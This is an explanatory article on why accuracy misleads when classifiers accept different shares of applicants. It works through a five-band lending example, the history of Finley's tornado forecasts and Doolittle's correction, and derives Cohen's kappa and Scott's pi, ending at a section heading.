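# Comparing classifiers that accept different shares of applicants: accuracy, Cohen's kappa and other chance-corrected measures

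## Applicants, decisions and the four possible outcomes

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two groups. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, and doctors use them to decide who needs a further test. People usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of its decisions that are right. That works poorly when two classifiers accept different shares of applicants, because a classifier can gain or lose accuracy by accepting more or fewer people, without getting better or worse at telling the two groups apart. Several measures are meant to correct for this. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It compares a classifier's accuracy with that of random decisions.

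Lending is a standard example in this literature. An applicant who would repay the loan is *qualified*, and whether an applicant is qualified is their *true label*. The lender doesn't know the label when the application comes in, so it has to guess from income, credit history and other information on the application, and then accept or reject the applicant.

Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, wrote in *Comment* that loans go bad slowly, so a lender typically has to wait at least a year for enough defaults to appear. The definition of default is also partly a convention. A lender might define it as being three months behind on payments, though four months could be more useful in a different economy.

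The worked example below assumes that every applicant has a correct label, including rejected applicants, whose repayment a real lender never observes. Žliobaitė (2015) makes the same assumption about her data in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*. Accuracy is measured against these labels, and Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) warn in *Reranking individuals* that biased labels would compromise any accuracy figure based on them.

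### Scores and thresholds

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them are qualified. The *base rate*, p, is the share of all applicants who are qualified, so here p = 0.2.

Most classifiers give each applicant a score before deciding yes or no. The score is often an estimate of the probability of repayment, and applicants can be ranked by it. In the example, the scores fall into five bands.

| Score band | Applicants | Qualified | Share qualified | Total accepted with the threshold just below this band |
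|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 600 |
| 5 (lowest) | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 1,000 |

The scores are informative, since the share of qualified people falls with each lower band, but they are far from perfect. Twenty people in the top band would default, and ten in the bottom band would repay. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt illustrate one credit score that cleanly separates people who would repay from those who would default, and another where the two groups overlap. They note that overlap is far more common.

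The lender turns scores into decisions by picking a *threshold* and accepting everyone above it. If the threshold is too low, the lender makes loans to many people who default, and if it is too high, it turns away many who would have repaid. The *acceptance rate*, q, is the share of all applicants whom the classifier accepts. With the threshold just below band 2, the lender accepts 200 people and q = 0.2. With the threshold just below band 3, the lender accepts 400 people and q = 0.4. Moving the threshold doesn't change anyone's score or rank.

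*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates the two steps with a weather example. The chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical question, while whether to take an umbrella is a decision, and two people who agree on the forecast can decide differently.

### The confusion table

A yes-or-no decision about an applicant who is or isn't qualified has four possible outcomes. A *confusion table* shows the number of applicants with each outcome. When the top two bands are accepted, 80 + 50 = 130 of the 200 accepted applicants are qualified, and the other counts in the table follow by subtraction.

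| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 130 (correct acceptances) | 70 (wrong rejections) | 200 |
| Unqualified | 70 (wrong acceptances) | 730 (correct rejections) | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy*, A, is the share of decisions that are correct, acceptances and rejections together. Here it is (130 + 730)/1,000 = 0.86.

Two other rates look at one row of the table at a time. The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom the lender accepts, 130/200 = 65%. The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants whom the lender accepts, 70/800 = 8.75%. The acceptance rate is a weighted average of the two, with the sizes of the two groups as weights:

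q = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate) = 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.0875 = 0.2.

One more symbol makes the later algebra short. Let t be the share of all applicants who are both accepted and qualified, which is 0.13 in the example. Then p, q and t fix the whole table:

- correct acceptances: t = 0.13
- wrong acceptances: q − t = 0.07
- wrong rejections: p − t = 0.07
- correct rejections: 1 − p − q + t = 0.73

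Adding the first and the last gives A = 1 − p − q + 2t, which is again 0.86. The true positive rate is t/p and the false positive rate is (q − t)/(1 − p).

This table has 70 mistakes of each kind only because the acceptance rate happens to equal the base rate. The rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections is q − p, because t cancels. A lender that accepts more people than are qualified must therefore make more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, however good its scores are. In the example, accepting the top three bands means accepting 400 applicants when only 200 are qualified. This produces 230 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections, and the difference of 200 equals the number of extra acceptances.

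Names and symbols vary between authors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, use the same four cells to compare a language model's verdicts with human ones. They call the base rate the "true prevalence" and write it π, while Žliobaitė uses π for the acceptance rate. Goethals and colleagues call the acceptance rate the "positive decision rate".

Acceptance is the positive outcome in everything above, so a wrong acceptance is a false positive. But people who build models to detect bad loans often call default the positive class. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that this swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative. Under that convention, the same decisions by the lender in the example would give a true positive rate of 730/800, or 91.25%, and a false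 positive rate of 70/200, or 35%.

Moving the threshold changes both rates. Accepting the top three bands instead of the top two raises the true positive rate from 65% to 85% and the false positive rate from 8.75% to 28.75%. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen qualified applicant outscores a randomly chosen unqualified one. For the five bands it is about 0.87, if ties within a band count as half. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same wherever the lender puts the threshold.

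### Why two classifiers accept different shares

Often nobody chose the acceptance rate. scikit-learn's standard classifiers use a hard-coded rule that predicts the positive class when its estimated probability is above 0.5. *Classification* explains that this threshold gives the fewest mistakes, provided the score is the true probability. But scores from real models are only estimates, and two models can rank the same applicants in the same order while giving them different scores. For example, if one model scores the five bands 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at a threshold of 0.5 the first accepts 200 people and the second accepts 400.

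Žliobaitė found differences of this sort when she trained three standard kinds of classifier on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records where the task is to predict who has a high income. In her test data, the base rate was 24.7%, meaning that share of people had a high income. Before any attempt to remove discrimination, all three classifiers gave positive predictions to a smaller share of people than this. Logistic regression gave them to about 20% of people, a decision tree to 19.6%, and naive Bayes to only 14% or 15%.

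A lender that chooses its threshold deliberately has little reason to use 0.5, because the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Wattenberg and colleagues use a hypothetical bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. If s is the probability of repayment, lending is profitable on average only when 300s is more than 700(1 − s), which means s above 0.7. Only band 1 of the example meets that condition, so this bank would accept 100 people, while a bank that loses less on a default might accept 200 or 400. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* works through a similar case with German credit data, where classifying a bad credit as good costs five times as much as the reverse. Tuning the threshold to those costs puts a larger share of people in the "bad" class without changing the ROC curve.

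Budgets and quotas set the acceptance rate more directly. A lender with money for 200 loans will put its threshold below band 2, whatever the scores there are. Gayler says that lenders using credit scoring routinely need to control how many applications they decline, both to manage the workload and to trade profit against volume of business. He gives this as a reason to prefer models that estimate a probability. With a model that outputs only "default" or "repay", the lender has no direct way to adjust the decline rate.

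Language models asked to answer "approve" or "deny" can also deny different shares of the same applications. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to decide thousands of real mortgage applications, all of which lenders had turned down. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, and a related model adapted for finance denied 50.4%, although both received identical applications and instructions. The models' answers didn't include scores, so there was no threshold to adjust to make the two rates equal.

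Attempts to reduce discrimination also change the overall acceptance rate, often as a side effect. A common goal is *demographic parity*, which requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. A lender that accepts too few women can reach it by accepting more women, which raises the overall rate, or by accepting fewer men, which lowers it. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two corrected models have the same accuracy and fairness scores, but one accepts a third of the applicants and the other accepts two thirds.

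This also happens with real data. One technique in Žliobaitė's experiment switches some training labels, changing equal numbers of accepted men to rejected and rejected women to accepted, which keeps the share of positive labels unchanged. Yet the decision tree's acceptance rate rose to 22.9%, from 19.6% when the classifier simply had no access to gender, and the rates for the other two methods rose by one or two percentage points.

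Goethals and colleagues found much larger changes in the acceptance rate when they ran seven bias-reduction methods on a version of the same census data, with a base rate of 23.9%. The uncorrected model accepted 24.7% of people. One method, which rewrites the data to remove information about gender, led to a classifier that accepted only 0.5%; rejecting nearly everyone makes the groups' acceptance rates nearly equal. Another, which reverses the model's least certain decisions, accepted 39.3%.

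Three of the seven methods change only the decisions and leave the original scores alone. They do more than move a single threshold. One sets a separate threshold for each group, and another flips some decisions at random. Because the scores were unchanged, all three methods had the same AUC as the uncorrected model, 0.843, but their acceptance rates were 15.1%, 16.7% and 39.3%.

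## How accuracy changes with the acceptance rate when the classifier stays the same

The three methods also differed in accuracy. Goethals and colleagues report 0.770, 0.793 and 0.728, in order of rising acceptance rate, compared with 0.806 for the uncorrected model. These differences come partly from the corrections, which treat men and women differently, and partly from accepting fewer or more people. Keeping one classifier's scores fixed and moving a single threshold isolates the effect of the acceptance rate.

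The formula for accuracy from the confusion table uses the base rate p, the acceptance rate q and the share t of applicants who are both accepted and qualified:

A = 1 − p − q + 2t.

*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a paper about the minimum score any useful classifier should beat, derives the same formula with counts instead of shares.

For a given set of applicants, p is fixed, so accuracy can change only through q and t. If two classifiers accept the same number of people, the more accurate one accepts more qualified people. If they accept different numbers, q also differs, and one may be more accurate because of q alone.

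### Accepting one more applicant

Suppose the lender lowers the threshold just enough to accept one more of its n applicants. Then q goes up by 1/n. If the new person is qualified, t also goes up by 1/n, and accuracy rises by 2/n − 1/n = 1/n. If the person is unqualified, t stays where it was and accuracy falls by 1/n. When the probability that this person is qualified is s, the expected change in accuracy is

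s/n − (1 − s)/n = (2s − 1)/n.

This is positive only when s is above one half. Accepting one more applicant therefore raises accuracy, on average, only if that applicant is more likely than not to be qualified. This rule holds whatever the base rate is and however many people the lender has already accepted.

The rule explains why 0.5 is such a common threshold. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, and so implicitly use a probability threshold of 0.5. Naive Bayes classifiers tend to give probability estimates too close to 0 or 1 even when they rank people correctly, so Elkan suggests choosing their threshold by experiment.

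In the five-band example, the same reasoning applies to whole bands. A lender that rejects all 1,000 people is right about the 800 unqualified ones. If it accepts band 1, it becomes right about 80 people and wrong about 20, a net gain of 60 correct decisions.

| Acceptance rate | Band just added | Decisions that become right | Decisions that become wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | – | 0.80 |
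| 0.1 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 40 | 160 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 20 | 180 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 390 | 0.20 |

Accuracy stays at 0.86 between acceptance rates of 0.1 and 0.2 because exactly half of band 2 is qualified, so accepting the band adds as many wrong acceptances as it removes wrong rejections. The lender makes 20 wrong acceptances and 120 wrong rejections when it accepts 100 people, and 70 of each when it accepts 200. Wattenberg and colleagues' hypothetical bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it would make $10,000 by accepting 100 people and lose $10,000 by accepting 200.

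The table also shows that rejecting everyone has a higher accuracy (0.80) than accepting 40% of applicants (0.74). Compared with rejecting everyone, accepting the top three bands corrects 170 errors and introduces 230 new ones. Yet it finds 170 of the 200 qualified people, while rejecting everyone finds none and requires no scores.

Meehl and Rosen (1955) described this problem in psychological testing. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, they argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. With the same scores, the five-band lender meets that standard when it accepts 100 or 200 people but not when it accepts 400.

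### The highest accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate

A better ranking would help the lender that accepts 40%, though only up to a point. The share t can't be larger than p, since there are only so many qualified people to accept, and it can't be larger than q. If the lender accepts fewer people than are qualified, the best it can do is t = q, which gives an accuracy of 1 − p + q. If it accepts more, the best is t = p, which gives 1 + p − q. Both cases fit in one expression:

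highest possible accuracy = 1 − |p − q|.

A lender can reach an accuracy of 1 only if its acceptance rate equals the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified. Otherwise, the highest possible accuracy falls by one percentage point for each percentage point between the two rates. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified and the lender accepts 400, at least 200 acceptances are wrong, so even a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of only 0.80. Rejecting everyone gives the same accuracy. Any classifier whose acceptance rate is more than twice the base rate is less accurate than rejecting everyone.

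Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a case of this kind in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a tutorial built on artificial examples. Among 10,000 people, 100 have a condition. A screening model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 others, for an accuracy of 0.949. A rule that never flags anyone has an accuracy of 0.990. Because the model flags 5.75% of people when only 1% have the condition, its accuracy could not exceed about 0.953 even if it flagged everyone who has the condition. The model is close to that maximum, which is still below the accuracy of the rule that flags no one.

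When most applicants are qualified, a classifier loses accuracy by accepting too few. Goethals and colleagues also ran their bias-reduction methods on records of US law students, about 89% of whom passed the bar exam. The uncorrected model predicted a pass for 95.4% of students and had an accuracy of 0.903. The method that reverses the least certain decisions lowered predicted passes to 71.1% and accuracy to 0.772. Because about 89% of students passed, even a perfect ranking could reach an accuracy of only about 0.82 with 71.1% predicted to pass. At least 0.08 of the 0.13 fall was therefore unavoidable at the new acceptance rate.

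### The accuracy of a random classifier

A random classifier accepts each applicant with probability q without looking at the application. Its choices have nothing to do with who is qualified, so on average a share p of the people it accepts are qualified, and t = pq. Putting this into the accuracy formula gives

R = 1 − p − q + 2pq = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Because p stays the same, R is a linear function of q. It runs from 1 − p, when the classifier rejects everyone, to p, when it accepts everyone. In the example, R = 0.8 − 0.6q.

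| Acceptance rate | Random classifier | Five-band classifier | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three columns start at 0.80 and end at 0.20 because a lender that rejects or accepts everyone makes the same decisions whatever its scores are. In between, the five-band classifier is more accurate than the random one because it accepts the best applicants first. Its accuracy changes at a rate of 2s − 1 as q grows. Since s falls from 0.8 in band 1 to 0.025 in band 5, accuracy rises, levels off and then falls increasingly steeply. For a random classifier, s always equals the base rate, so the slope is constant.

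The numbers for the random classifier are averages. Van de Bijl and colleagues use a slightly different version, which draws a fixed number of people at random and has the same average accuracy. The number of qualified people in the draw then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. In the example, a draw of 200 people contains 40 qualified people on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. About 95% of such draws would give an accuracy within 0.02 of the average, 0.68.

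Since the line is straight, it is highest at one end, unless p is one half and the line is flat. The most accurate random rule therefore rejects everyone when fewer than half are qualified and accepts everyone when more than half are. On the full Adult dataset, the census records used by Žliobaitė and by Goethals and colleagues, van de Bijl and colleagues calculate that rejecting everyone gives an accuracy of 0.761. A follow-up, *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023), proves that no rule that ignores the inputs does better on average.

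The straight line also shows that a useless classifier can be more accurate than a useful one. A lender that accepted 50 of the 1,000 applicants at random would have an expected accuracy of 0.77, while the lender that accepts the top three bands has an accuracy of only 0.74.

### Žliobaitė's threshold experiment

Žliobaitė (2015) showed the same pattern in real data. She split the Adult data at random into two halves and trained a logistic regression on one half to predict who has a high income. She was studying gender discrimination and left gender out of the model's inputs. The model then estimated the probability of a high income for each person in the other half. She raised the threshold on this probability from 0 to 1, which lowered the acceptance rate from 100% to 0%, and plotted the accuracy at each acceptance rate beside that of a random classifier.

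The accuracy curves of the logistic regression and the random classifier get closer as the acceptance rate approaches either extreme, and they meet at both. The base rate in the test data is 24.7%, so the random classifier's accuracy runs from 0.753 down to 0.247. Naive Bayes and a decision tree gave similar results. Arithmetic guarantees that the curves meet at the extremes for any classifier on any data, but the height of the classifier's curve in between depends on the data and the model.

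Žliobaitė concluded that when two classifiers have different acceptance rates, the more accurate one is not necessarily better at classifying. She raised the point because researchers typically compared classifiers designed to avoid discrimination by plotting each one's accuracy against its discrimination. They often measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Removing it often changes the overall acceptance rate too, so the plots could compare accuracies at different acceptance rates.

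Measured discrimination also changed with the acceptance rate. In her experiment, the difference between men's and women's acceptance rates shrank to zero when the classifier accepted everyone or no one, although the model was no fairer than at other acceptance rates. A method could therefore appear to reduce discrimination just by moving the threshold. She proposed dividing the difference by the largest difference possible at the same acceptance rate, and replacing accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the accuracy a random classifier would achieve.

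Nine years later, Goethals and colleagues found that benchmark studies still commonly compared accuracies at unequal acceptance rates, and listed six examples. Their own results on the Adult data show how misleading this can be. The classifier that accepted only 0.5% of people had an accuracy of 0.766, while the method that accepted 39.3% had an accuracy of 0.728. But the first classifier's AUC was only 0.623, compared with 0.843 for the scores behind the second method. A random classifier would have an accuracy of about 0.758 at the first acceptance rate and 0.556 at the second, so the first classifier beat chance by only about 0.008, while the second method beat it by about 0.172.

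Comparisons of this kind can have flaws besides unequal acceptance rates. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) describes two. The methods may start from different underlying models, or they may satisfy the fairness requirement to different degrees. Cruz and Hardt controlled for both in thousands of evaluations. None of the methods they could test had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than a much older approach, which takes the most accurate model available and adjusts its decisions afterwards.

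### Base rate and acceptance rate

Critics of accuracy usually complain about unbalanced data, where one group is much larger than the other. That complaint is about the base rate of the data, and it is separate from the problem with the acceptance rate of the classifier. Another way of writing accuracy makes the difference clearer:

A = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate).

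Testing the classifier on a different population changes p, while moving the threshold changes the true and false positive rates. The tutorial by Baygin and colleagues has one example of each.

In their base-rate example, the classifier accepts 80% of the positive cases and rejects 90% of the negative ones at every base rate. As the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900 because the test data contain a larger share of negative cases, which the classifier gets right more often.

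In their threshold example, Baygin and colleagues apply five thresholds to the same 2,000 scored cases, with the base rate fixed at 10%. The highest threshold accepts about 11% of cases and has an accuracy of 0.94. The lowest accepts about 27% and has an accuracy of 0.82, which is worse than the 0.90 from rejecting everyone. They also suppose that missing a positive case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The most accurate threshold then has the highest cost, at 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, and the least accurate has the lowest, at 274.

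The two problems are easy to confuse because a change in the base rate usually changes the acceptance rate too. With the threshold below band 2, the lender in the running example accepts 65% of qualified applicants and 8.75% of unqualified ones. If half of all applicants were qualified, and the threshold and those two rates stayed the same, the lender would accept 37% of applicants instead of 20%, and its accuracy would be 0.78 instead of 0.86. When two classifiers are applied to the same applicants, the base rate is the same for both and gives neither an advantage, but their acceptance rates can still differ, so accuracy can still be misleading.

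A measure that corrects for the base rate may therefore still depend on the acceptance rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language models to act as judges, requires a measure that stays the same when the mix of positive and negative test cases changes, which concerns only the base rate. Goethals and colleagues note that some fairness studies responded to unbalanced data by adding F1, precision or the true positive rate. But these measures, like accuracy, describe a classifier at one threshold.

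*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) makes the more general point that a model's expected loss is meaningful only given a rule for setting its threshold. One such rule is to accept a chosen share of cases. If two classifiers accept the same share, their accuracies can be compared, but the result holds only for that share. Suppose a rival to the five-band classifier has 70 qualified people among its top 100 applicants and 140 among its top 200. The rival is less accurate if both classifiers accept 100 people (0.84 against 0.86) but more accurate if both accept 200 (0.88 against 0.86).

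## Subtracting the accuracy of a random classifier

Much of the work on correcting accuracy for chance goes back to a dispute about tornado forecasts. In July 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of experimental forecasts. He had forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) pools the monthly counts into a single table in *The Finley Affair*.

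| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Forecasting a tornado corresponds to accepting an applicant, so the base rate is 51/2,803, or 1.8%, and the acceptance rate is 100/2,803, or 3.6%. Finley's accuracy was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. An earlier letter to *Science*, signed only "G.", had made the same point, saying that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95% (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). Because Finley made 100 tornado forecasts and only 51 tornadoes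 occurred, his accuracy could not have exceeded 98.25%, compared with 98.18% for never forecasting one.

Gilbert corrected for chance by calculating how many hits a forecaster would get by what he called "random prognostication". Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions (1.8%), so 100 tornado forecasts placed at random would get 1.82 hits on average. Finley got 28, about 15 times as many. Gilbert attributed the 26.18 hits above chance to skill.

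He then turned this surplus into a score. There were 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, a tornado occurred, or both. Gilbert subtracted the 1.82 chance hits from the 28 hits and from the 123 occasions, and divided: 26.18/121.18 = 0.216. Forecasters still use this measure, under names such as the Gilbert skill score. It doesn't count the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado as successes, so it isn't a correction of accuracy. (The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure that November, which the statistical literature now calls Youden's J.)

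### Doolittle's formula and his objection to it

In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied Gilbert's correction to accuracy. By chance, Finley would have made, on average, 1.82 correct tornado forecasts and 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.82 correct forecasts of no tornado, or about 2,655.6 in all. He made 2,708 correct forecasts, which is 52.4 more than chance. A perfect forecaster would have made 2,803, which is 147.4 more than chance. Doolittle divided 52.4 by 147.4 and got 0.355, which equals Cohen's kappa for Finley's table.

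Doolittle denied that the number had any scientific value, and he disagreed with Gilbert about what Finley had done wrong. Gilbert thought the error was to treat forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornado as equally difficult, while Doolittle thought it was to average the success rates of such different kinds of forecast at all. He wrote that subtracting chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Finley was right 28% of the time when he forecast a tornado and 99.1% of the time when he forecast none. His overall 96.6% is an average of these two figures, and it is close to the second only because 96% of his forecasts were of no tornado.

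His earlier measure, from 1885, had treated the two kinds separately. By that measure, skill accounted for 92.3% of the success of Finley's tornado forecasts but only 14.7% of the success of his forecasts of no tornado. The German meteorologist Köppen went further in 1893. He thought expressing the worth of a forecast in one number was almost as impossible as expressing the worth of a person or a nation that way.

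Ebert and Milne, who prefer Peirce's measure for rare and severe events, have some sympathy with Doolittle. Part of his objection can be answered with arithmetic. If the number of tornado forecasts stays fixed, moving one from a district without a tornado to a district with one adds one hit and one correct forecast of no tornado. The surplus over chance is therefore the same for both kinds of correct forecast. In Finley's case it is 26.18 for each, which gives the total of 52.4.

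Kappa adds false alarms and misses, and swapping the two counts doesn't change its value. A table with 23 false alarms and 72 misses would also give 0.355, though people living in those districts would probably have preferred one set of errors to the other.

### Heidke and Cohen

The formula had little influence under Doolittle's name. Heidke published a skill score in 1926 that is identical to it when there are two categories, and meteorologists have called it the Heidke skill score ever since. Murphy lists it among several measures from the 1880s that later authors rediscovered and renamed.

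Cohen developed the formula for a different problem. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt explain in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that he introduced kappa to measure agreement between two raters on a nominal scale, meaning a set of categories with no natural order. For example, two psychiatrists might diagnose the same patients. Neither diagnosis counts as the truth, so researchers measured how far the two agreed, usually by the percentage of cases in which they did. Uebersax, a researcher at Duke University, recounts that Cohen wanted a second figure beside this percentage, for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

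*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, teaching material on medical statistics, shows why percentage agreement isn't enough. In its example, observers A and B answer yes or no about the same subjects and agree on 80% of them. Observer C also agrees with A on 80% of subjects, but answers no every time. Observer D's answers are statistically independent of A's, yet the two agree on 68% of subjects.

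Many other agreement measures have since been built on kappa, and *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews them. To grade a classifier with kappa, we treat the true labels as one rater and the classifier's decisions as the other. The percentage agreement is then the accuracy.

### The formula for kappa

The derivation has two steps. The first is to subtract the random accuracy R from the accuracy A. Since A = 1 − p − q + 2t and R = 1 − p − q + 2pq, most of the terms cancel:

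A − R = 2(t − pq).

Here t is the share of all applicants who are both accepted and qualified, and pq is the average value of t for a random classifier with the same acceptance rate. The factor of 2 appears because, with q fixed, a lender can accept one more qualified person only by rejecting an unqualified one, which corrects two decisions.

Both lenders in the five-band example have an accuracy of 0.86, but A − R is 2(0.08 − 0.02) = 0.12 for the lender that accepts 100 people and 2(0.13 − 0.04) = 0.18 for the one that accepts 200.

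The second step allows for how much room there was to improve on chance. An accuracy of 1 would exceed chance by 1 − R, which is 0.26 for the first lender and 0.32 for the second. Dividing the improvement by this room gives kappa:

κ = (A − R)/(1 − R).

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures by Artstein and Poesio, describes the ratio as the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that was observed. A classifier with no errors has a kappa of 1, a random classifier has a kappa of about 0, and a classifier that does worse than chance has a kappa below 0. Kappa cannot reach 1 when the acceptance rate differs from the base rate.

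| | 100 accepted | 200 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, A | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random accuracy, R | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Improvement over chance, A − R | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Room for improvement, 1 − R | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The formula also works with more than two categories. R is then the sum, over all categories, of the share of cases that truly belong to the category multiplied by the share that the classifier assigns to it.

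For two categories there is a version that uses only the counts in the confusion table. Let a be the number of correct acceptances, b wrong acceptances, c wrong rejections and d correct rejections, with n applicants in total. Then t − pq = (ad − bc)/n². The room for improvement, 1 − R, is the probability that a random classifier makes a mistake. It can do so by accepting an unqualified person or by rejecting a qualified one, so 1 − R = q(1 − p) + p(1 − q). Writing these shares as counts and cancelling n² gives

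κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)].

For the lender that accepts 200 people, the top is 2(130 × 730 − 70 × 70) = 180,000 and the bottom is 200 × 800 + 200 × 800 = 320,000, so kappa is again 0.56. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves the formula unchanged. Kappa is therefore the same whether acceptance or rejection is the positive outcome, unlike the true and false positive rates.

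Kappa is easiest to interpret as a reduction in errors. The formula rearranges to

κ = 1 − (1 − A)/(1 − R),

where 1 − A is the classifier's error rate and 1 − R is the random classifier's. Both lenders in the table make 140 errors. A random classifier would make 260 errors on average if it accepted 100 people and 320 if it accepted 200. The first lender therefore makes 46% fewer errors than chance and the second makes 56% fewer. Finley made 95 errors where chance would have produced 147.4, a cut of 36%. Ebert and Milne criticize some claims about kappa as a measure of skill, but they have no complaint about this reading.

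### Why the random classifier has the same acceptance rate

The same formula works when R is the accuracy of a baseline other than this random classifier, but it then produces a different measure. *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance* (Warrens, 2008) shows that ten measures, including accuracy, all become the same measure when corrected for chance in the same way. Which measure they become depends only on the accuracy expected from chance. Three different expectations give Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, and Goodman and Kruskal's lambda.

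Cohen's version takes both the base rate and the acceptance rate from the confusion table. Warrens describes a way to derive R without random classifiers, by keeping the lender's decisions fixed, shuffling the true labels, and averaging the accuracy over every possible order of the labels. This average is exactly pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Shuffling doesn't change how many people the lender accepts or how many are qualified, but it removes any connection between being accepted and being qualified.

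A chance correction can rank classifiers differently from accuracy only if the baseline varies from classifier to classifier. If all classifiers had the same baseline B for a given set of applicants, the corrected score (A − B)/(1 − B) would rise whenever accuracy A rose, so the ranking would be the same as for accuracy. In kappa, the baseline varies with the acceptance rate, which a classifier can change without using any information about the applicants.

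The table below applies four baselines to the five-band lender. Each cell gives the corrected score, with the baseline's accuracy in brackets.

| Baseline | 100 accepted | 200 accepted | 400 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same acceptance rate (Cohen's kappa) | 0.46 (0.74) | 0.56 (0.68) | 0.41 (0.56) |
| Random, pooled rates (Scott's pi) | 0.45 (0.745) | 0.56 (0.68) | 0.38 (0.58) |
| Always the commoner answer | 0.30 (0.80) | 0.30 (0.80) | −0.30 (0.80) |
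| Fair coin | 0.72 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.50) | 0.48 (0.50) |

The fair coin, which accepts half of all applicants, and the rule that always gives the more common answer are fixed baselines. Subtracting the accuracy of either one therefore leaves the first two lenders tied, as they are on accuracy alone.

Scott's pi, proposed in 1955, is older than kappa and also measures agreement between raters. It assumes that two raters who were guessing would use any given category at the same rate, and it estimates that rate by averaging their actual rates. For the lender that accepts 100 people, the average of the base rate and the acceptance rate is 0.15, and the baseline is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. This baseline is higher than kappa's by (p − q)²/2, so pi is never larger than kappa, and the two are equal when the acceptance rate matches the base rate.

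The difference between pi and kappa is often small. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people label 100 sentences from dialogues as statements or requests for information. They agree on 70 sentences. One person labels 30 sentences as statements and the other labels 40, which gives a pi of 0.341 and a kappa of 0.348.

Pooling makes sense for two raters applying the same instructions, where a difference between their rates might be a fault, but it makes less sense for a lender and a set of true labels. The share of qualified applicants is a fact about the applicants, and averaging it with the lender's acceptance rate gives a number that describes neither. A lender that accepted 15% of these applicants at random would have an accuracy of 0.71, not 0.745. Pi does give a lower score to a lender whose acceptance rate is far from the base rate, and some people may want that, but a lender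 with money for only 100 loans can't raise its acceptance rate.

### The rule that always gives the commoner answer

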